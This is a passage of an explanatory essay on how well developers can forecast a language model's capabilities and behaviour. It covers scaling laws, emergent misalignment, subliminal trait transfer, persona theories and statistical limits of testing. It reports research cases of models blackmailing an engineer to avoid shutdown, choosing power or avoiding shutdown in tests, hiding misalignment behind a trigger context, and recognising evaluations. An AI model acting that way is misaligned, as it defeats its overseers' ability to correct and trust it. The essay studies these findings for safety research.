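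The OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning such a model on a small amount of benign data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data had nothing to do with alignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to distrust this repair. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a standing instruction made the prompt look like the original programming data, the model was again substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions. The additional training had made the misalignment depend on a context that the usual test left out.

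### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader of the training data in emergent misalignment would at least notice the security holes. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where the data apparently contains nothing a reader could notice. This case matters because developers often train one model on text that another has written.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to display some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no references to cats. The student sometimes acquires the trait and, when asked for its favourite animal, answers with an enthusiastic pun about cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1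 family, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that violent tendencies can also pass between models through data with no references to violence.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models (the networks before fine-tuning). This suggests that the numbers don't contain a code, since any capable model should be able to pick one up. Cloud's team also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the base model matters. Roughly, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

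A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the idea. Its output is a times the first input plus b times the second. The teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Training then raises the teacher's a to 1, so it gives 1 on the input (1, 0), and this output is the trait. The student is never trained on that input. It learns only to copy the teacher on the unrelated input (1, 1), where the teacher gives 1 and the student at first gives 0. Gradient descent raises the student's two weights equally until they add up to 1, so a = b = 0.5. The student now gives 0.5 on (1, 0), halfway to the trait.

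Suppose the student had started with a = 0 and b = 2 instead. Its output on (1, 1) would be 2, which is too high, so training would lower both weights and end at a = −0.5 and b = 1.5. On (1, 0) the student would now give −0.5, which is further from the trait than the 0 it gave before training. From either starting point, the student learns to copy the teacher perfectly on the training input.

The general argument has the same form. If training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, its outputs change by about Jδ, where J is the table of slopes of each output with respect to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same slopes, so one step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights in the direction JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of that direction and δ is the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative.

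This argument applies to small steps and establishes only the direction of change. The overlap could be zero or tiny, so the theorem doesn't imply that a student trained on numbers will ever mention cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. This explanation is compatible with the theorem, because the size of the effect may well depend on the method. It is harder to check for the GPT models, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

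### Scoring the data before training

If reading the training data isn't enough, a developer might measure how a model responds to it. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this with persona vectors, which represent a character trait such as malice or flattery as a direction in the space of a network's activations.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find the direction using only a plain-language description of the trait. One runs the model under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, v, is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it.

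To score a set of training data, Chen and colleagues feed the model each prompt together with the answer that the data supply. They measure how far the activations lie along v. Then they let the model write its own answer to the same prompt, and take the same measurement. The score is the average difference:

score = average of (a_data − a_own) · v / |v|

Here a_data and a_own are the activations for the supplied answer and for the model's own answer. Suppose the measurements for one prompt are 3 and 1, and for another 0.5 and 0.5. The differences are 2 and 0, so the score, which is their average, is 1. A request for a story about a murderer will raise the reading for malice whatever the answer, so only the difference between the two measurements shows what training would change.

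Chen and colleagues calculated the score before training and reported that it correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed afterwards. The score can therefore forecast a trait, but only if somebody names the trait first. A developer about to train on insecure code in 2024 could have scored the data for malice, but would have needed a reason to think of malice, which the experts in the survey evidently did not have.

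Other measurements give some warning. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use them to predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. The OpenAI researchers identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activations that distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. This feature sometimes showed that a training procedure was producing misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did, which is useful for monitoring a training run but can't give a warning before the run begins.

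### The persona selection model

Designers can't tell from a score for one trait which traits to look for, but a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) might help them. They argue that during pretraining a language model learns to imitate the many characters in its data, including real people, fictional ones and fictional AIs. Later training, they argue, refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They acknowledge that the idea is not new, but they state it in a form that yields predictions. Under this theory, designers can forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training should make the Assistant more like that character.

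A calculation with invented numbers shows how this applies to insecure code. Suppose the model starts with a 1% weight on the Assistant being malicious and 99% on it being helpful. A malicious character puts a security hole into ordinary code half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the weights are in the ratio 0.01 × 0.5 to 0.99 × 0.01, which makes malice about 34% likely. After two, it is about 96% likely. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both characters will probably supply it, so the answer is weak evidence of which one is speaking and the weights hardly change. This matches the control experiment with educational code.

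The theory also makes sense of some odder results. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Others trained a model on documents saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing this. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude told employees at the company's office that it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to say this, but a human character might well say it.

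All these results were known before Marks and colleagues published their account, so explaining them supports the account less than predicting them would have. The theory can also fit many different outcomes. A sarcastic, careless or incompetent character might write insecure code too, and incompetence doesn't imply a wish to enslave people. Without a way to measure each character's weight beforehand, the theory doesn't explain why the rate is 20% in GPT-4o and 6% in Qwen. Taken literally, the calculation above would make malice almost certain after 6,000 examples.

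Evidence from inside the networks gives the theory some independent support. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that grew stronger when they fine-tuned models on harmful data. Strengthening individual features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closer to prediction, because it extracted the relevant directions before any misaligned model had been trained, although earlier work had already shown that personas were a good place to look.

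Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. On one view, the network is like a simulation engine and has no aims beyond those of the Assistant character it simulates. On another, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves them. If the second view is right, designers who knew the character thoroughly would still fail to predict some of the network's behaviour.

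### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic has used much the same reasoning to explain a failure in its own products. In 2025 it published tests in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4, Anthropic's newest model family at the time, also behaved this way, though nobody at the company had set out to train it to do so.

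In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that let a model take actions such as sending an email. They hypothesise that the model, given a dramatic scenario and tools, continued the story as the AIs in its pretraining text, many of them from science fiction, would have.

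Several findings support this. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, alignment should have got worse during reinforcement learning, but it improved. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effects of safety training were partly tied to the Claude character. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behaved well. The finished model misbehaved less in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger collection that added documents about Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

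The experiments show that fiction can change this behaviour. They are weaker evidence that fiction caused it, because good stories might reduce blackmail whatever caused the tendency. A more direct test would be to remove the stories about hostile AIs from the pretraining data and retrain the model, which would be very expensive for a large model.

The same work also gives evidence of how well a developer can forecast the effects of its own training. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced dilemmas much like those in the tests and did nothing wrong. To their surprise, this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when they generated answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens. They then matched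 that result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude merely advised a user who faced a dilemma.

Kutasov and colleagues had seen how much the reasons mattered, so they expected that teaching the constitution through documents would work well, and it did. But this explanation let them predict only the direction of the effect, and they made the prediction after learning from experiments that their first guess was poor.

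### Learning as a complex dynamical system

Some philosophers think that better theories can help designers only to a limited extent. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat training as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes over time according to a rule. In training, the state is the list of weights and the rule is the update procedure. They argue that training, like complex natural systems, is sensitive to how it starts and to its surroundings, and has feedback between its parts.

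A formula from population biology replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Repeating it can turn a small difference in starting values into a large one. After ten rounds, 0.51 has become 0.530, and 0.52 has become 0.996. In neural networks, Stein and Raidl say, the method for choosing the starting weights matters most. Changing one setting in that method can determine whether training succeeds, and in one set of experiments it changed the error on test data by up to 12 percentage points.

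Training involves feedback because the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others, so every step changes the slopes that determine the next step. Nobody has a manageable formula for the final weights of a realistic network. The outcome also depends on the network's surroundings, which here are the training data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the trained network's answers changed on 16 of 30 test images. Someone who had inspected both sets of data would have had no reason to expect any difference.

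These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will work out a network's exact weights by studying its specification. They aren't a proof, because Stein and Raidl use a loose, qualitative definition of sensitivity. Stein and Raidl also point out an important difference from natural systems. A weather forecaster can't measure the atmosphere exactly, and the errors grow, but researchers who train a network know the starting weights, the data and the rule, so they can run the procedure and observe the result. For a large model this is expensive, and the answer comes only at the end of training, but that is still before the public uses the system.

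Stein and Raidl accept that a system can be sensitive in its details and still regular at a coarser level. The 50 image classifiers had different starting weights but almost identical average scores. Emergent misalignment is also fairly regular. It appeared in models from different companies and after training on several kinds of data, so small differences in the starting weights don't explain why experts failed to predict it. They could have found it by fine-tuning one model and asking it about something other than code. Its frequency is much less regular, so developers still have to train the model to measure it.

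## Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

A developer who has to train a model to find out what it does can train a small one first. Researchers commonly train a series of small models, measure how something changes with size, and extend the trend to a larger model they haven't built yet. This works very well for a language model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, but people rarely care about loss for its own sake.

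### The formula for average error

Researchers call the average penalty the loss, and a fitted formula that gives it from a model's size, data or computing power is a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. For example, even a perfect predictor would have to assign some probability to several colours after "my favourite colour is". The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of text.

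Both extra terms shrink slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, whatever the model's starting size. Halving that term takes nearly eight times as many weights.

They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each model's final loss. They then found the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

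The team also trained Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520. The size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the token that came next.

Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the measurements from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly because the computer search for those constants had stopped too early. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which changes the forecasts as follows.

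| | Original constants | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Size term at 70 billion weights | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Forecast loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Forecast with ten times the weights and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two formulas forecast nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their forecasts diverge for larger models. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and training tokens, the original formula forecasts a loss lower than the re-fitted formula allows for any model, however large.

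The correction also removed a contradiction between the original paper's three methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer can swap 1% of the weights for 1% more text without using more compute. Under the original constants, that swap would have improved Chinchilla, because the extra text would have lowered the loss by about 0.00046 and the missing weights would have raised it by 0.00028. Yet the other two methods had put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per weight, which is what Chinchilla had. Under the re-fit, the two changes in loss almost cancel, so all three methods agree.

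A scaling law also holds only for one way of building models, so a team that changes the training text or the architecture has to fit new constants. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, complains more generally that predictions in deep learning usually apply only within closely related settings. The law of gravity describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit, but machine learning has few results that apply as broadly.

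### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fitted a simpler formula, whose only input was the total computing power used in training, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they forecast its final loss on the company's own code, and the forecast was very close. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size or how much computing power its training took.

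The researchers also tried to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve programming problems. They sorted the problems into groups by difficulty and extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. This worked for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one.

The report also described a task, hindsight neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. The task is to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better. Wei and colleagues found similar reversals in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). They took eleven tasks on which performance had fallen as models grew, tested still larger models, and found that performance rose again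 on six.

### Why average error leaves abilities open

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a model must get every step right, with the same chance of success at each. A model that gets 50% of steps right completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time (0.9^10), and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Accuracy per step can therefore improve steadily across a series of models while the task score stays at zero and then climbs steeply.

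This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion weights, when their scores jumped.

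Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. The usual score for arithmetic gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how many digits were wrong, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they could also see that the small models did better than chance. In a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

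Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual progress, but also that jumps appear on some multiple-choice questions, which involve no long chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in a score needn't mean that anything changed abruptly inside the network. The jump can still matter to a designer, because someone who wants a program that runs has no use for one that is nearly correct.

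A smoother score helps with forecasting only if the designer knows which score to use and can extrapolate it very precisely. If the forecast success rate for each step is 97% and the true rate is 99%, the forecast for a ten-step task is 74% and the true rate is 90%. For a hundred-step task, the forecast is 5% and the true rate is 37%.

Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem. As a model grows, it may assign a higher probability to the right answer but start getting the question wrong because the probability of a wrong answer rises faster and overtakes it. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it doesn't measure how probable each alternative was.

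Later work partly supports both sides. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes and found that those with equal loss did about equally well on a task. On some tasks, though, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when smoother scores were used. Someone who knew that level could have forecast the ability, but the researchers found the levels from models that had already passed them.

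Snell and colleagues (2024) found a partial way round this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning small models on the task itself makes the jump appear at a smaller size, and training on more examples moves it further. By extrapolating from these shifts back to the case of no fine-tuning, the researchers could sometimes predict whether a model with up to four times the computing power would have the ability. That range is useful, but much smaller than the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss.

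Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier results for 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 39% of them. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could make a predictable trend disappear. The 39% figure comes from fairly small models, many of which could barely do the tasks, so it may understate how often larger models improve predictably, but forecasters have to work from small models.

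### OpenAI's error series

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on code from its own codebase held out of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described in *Perplexity and Intelligence* which abilities had appeared at which loss. The table adds the typical probability that each loss implies for the next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
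|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A rise from 40% to 47% gives no indication that a model will begin to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Pachocki agrees that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last row but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

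The loss itself also began to fall much faster than its earlier trend suggested. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about eleven months at the new rate and would have taken more than six years at the old one.

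Scaling laws forecast loss from size and data, not dates, so this doesn't count against them. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with the work. People inside the company who knew those plans may well have expected the drop. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart drawn against training computation. Until someone publishes that, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop a scaling law would have forecast.

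There are also some doubts about the measurements. The blogger thezvi collected several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, including the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into ten tokens and another into eight, a model with a total penalty of 10 has a loss per token of 1.0 under the first and 1.25 under the second, even though it predicted the passage equally well. A change like this could shift the early part of the series, but it couldn't easily explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

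A more serious limitation is that the series covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3, so ranking the models by loss would wrongly put it first.

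Reinforcement learning may follow predictable patterns of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that a model's success rate on held-out problems rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling as training continues. The researchers used the early part of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time to forecast its final result. But the held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve predicts how well the model will learn what its trainers are teaching it, not what else it will learn.

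### The record of capability forecasts

Another approach is to extrapolate benchmark scores directly, without first predicting the loss. No single benchmark works for long, because models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one index. The index rates model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, and the gap between them determines a model's expected score. Because old and new benchmarks overlap for a while, the index can compare early models with recent ones.

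The best score on this index has been remarkably steady, rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding seven months at that rate gives about 158 for March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55. (This isn't a proper test of the trend, since Epoch used those same models to fit it.)

The index has risen steadily only since April 2024. Epoch AI found that it began to rise 90% faster that month, around the time that developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A forecast that extended the trend from 2022 and 2023 would have been too low, by a larger amount each month. Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

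Which models are in the data may also matter. METR investigated Anthropic's unreleased models and estimated that abilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With public models alone, one could still argue that little had changed apart from a single jump. METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration.

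People who forecast AI progress by judgement have mostly underestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about AI in the following years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their answers with events. AI specialists had given an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later achieved on three standard benchmarks, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability on each. These questions are harder than the ones scaling laws are used to answer, because the forecasters had to guess how much money and ingenuity companies would put into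 AI as well as how much the models would improve as a result.

### Forecasting what a model will tend to do

All of these methods forecast how well a system will perform. A designer also wants to know what the system will tend to do when it could do several things, such as whether it will point out a security hole or quietly leave one in. Loss gives almost no information about this, because a model with a lower loss is better at continuing the words of both honest advisers and swindlers. For example, the ordinary GPT-4o and the version that became hostile after training on insecure code came from the same base model, and so from the same point in OpenAI's series.

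Researchers can still measure a tendency in small models and extrapolate it to larger ones, and a few have tried. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that larger models were more likely to repeat back an opinion the user had expressed. On questions about philosophy and language research, their largest model did so more than 90% of the time.

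Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) came nearer to a true scaling law in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They measured how well a simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the prompt was a test or ordinary use, using 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. The classifier did better on larger models, roughly following a power law like the size term in Chinchilla's formula. The power law doesn't forecast whether a model will act differently because its activations contain information about being tested.

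*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, tests whether larger models fail more consistently. Suppose the right answer is 10. If one model always outputs 14, and another outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error comes entirely from a consistent bias, and the second's entirely from variation between attempts. The researchers measured the share of error that came from variation. Longer reasoning raised this share in every case they tested. The effect of size depended on the experiment, so a designer could not apply the trend from one experiment to another. In several settings, larger models were less consistent.

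Tendencies are harder to extrapolate than loss, partly because they can involve rare events. The loss averages over so many tokens that chance hardly affects it, while a harmful action might turn up once in many thousands of conversations. Developers also keep the recipe fixed when they fit a scaling law, but the later training that shapes a model's character changes from one release to the next. Some researchers try to forecast rare behaviour from test samples, and others use the persona vectors described in the previous section to forecast shifts from training data, but neither method extrapolates from small models to large ones.

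According to IT之家, Kaplan pointed to automated misalignment scores for Anthropic's models that fall as the pretrained model gets larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower is better, but the trend rests on only four models, and Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates it. OpenAI expects that awareness to increase further as loss falls. A developer who extrapolated the trend to a larger model might forecast its score correctly and still be wrong about how it would behave with real users.

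## What testing can establish about untested behaviour

Once a model exists, its developer can run it instead of extrapolating from smaller models. Testers give it a set of prompts, record what it does and count the failures. But test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while language models in public use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Testers therefore have to infer how the model will behave on inputs they haven't tried, and simple arithmetic limits how much they can infer.

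### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and testers try n requests picked at random. Each request has a 1 − p chance of succeeding, so the chance that they all succeed is (1 − p)^n. If the model fails 1% of the time, a test of 100 requests will find no failures 37% of the time. A test of 1,000 requests will almost always find at least one.

To turn a clean result into an upper limit on p, statisticians commonly find the failure rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

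If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Over 10 million uses, a rate of 0.03% means 3,000 failures. The true number could well be zero, but the test doesn't rule out 3,000. A company might accept 3,000 misquoted film titles, but probably not 3,000 wiped hard drives. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million trials without a failure.

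The formula holds only if one trial doesn't affect another and the testers notice every failure. The test requests must also come from the same mix as requests in real use, which is hard to arrange for a new product.

Suppose a model fails on one in ten requests written in Welsh and on no others. If all 10,000 test requests are in English, the model passes them all and the calculated limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. If 1% of real requests are in Welsh, the failure rate in use is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. Testing a million English requests would lower the calculated limit to 0.0003% but would not change the real rate. Similarly, any number of successful runs by the CoinRun agent with the coin at the right-hand end would have given no information about levels with the coin elsewhere.

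### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only success or failure loses some information. A language model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on another attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured the chance that each prompt produces a given bad behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability.

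Researchers can estimate the probability that a model will respond to a prompt with a given behaviour by running the prompt a hundred times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, which takes much less computation.

Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the more prompts people send, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things like the highest flood in a century, describes how such maximums grow. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow one of the theory's standard patterns, the Gumbel distribution. The score of the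 worst prompt among n should then lie on a straight line:

score = c + d · ln n

They fit the constants c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Score | Chance that the worst prompt causes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | −2.08 | 0.03% |
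| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | −1.39 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | −0.69 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 0 | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.69 to the score. Testers who ran these 1,000 prompts once each would very probably see no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will include one that produces a failure more than a third of the time.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions out of a model. They used small samples of these prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in much larger samples. When they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared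 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

A factor of ten is a loose standard. A forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true value were anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. Such a forecast is still more useful to a developer than a clean test that gives no estimate.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down under different standing instructions, such as an instruction to act as a health assistant. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points on questions where none of the instructions in the test had led the model to choose the bad option, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently in open-ended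 work.

Small chances of harm add up over many prompts, even if no prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

The method has been checked only for use up to about a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of requests would extend the fitted line well beyond the evidence. Because the fit uses ten prompts, a different sample can give a noticeably different line. The researchers also drew the prompts for test and use from the same source, as the 3/n limit requires, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Like persona vectors, the method also requires somebody to name the behaviour first.

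### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from records of that use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that people had with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

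Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series to test whether replaying conversations can predict how often a model will misbehave. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did so in 7.

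Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption works well when successive models behave alike, but it cannot predict a change. For the misbehaviours whose rates did change by at least that factor, replaying was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

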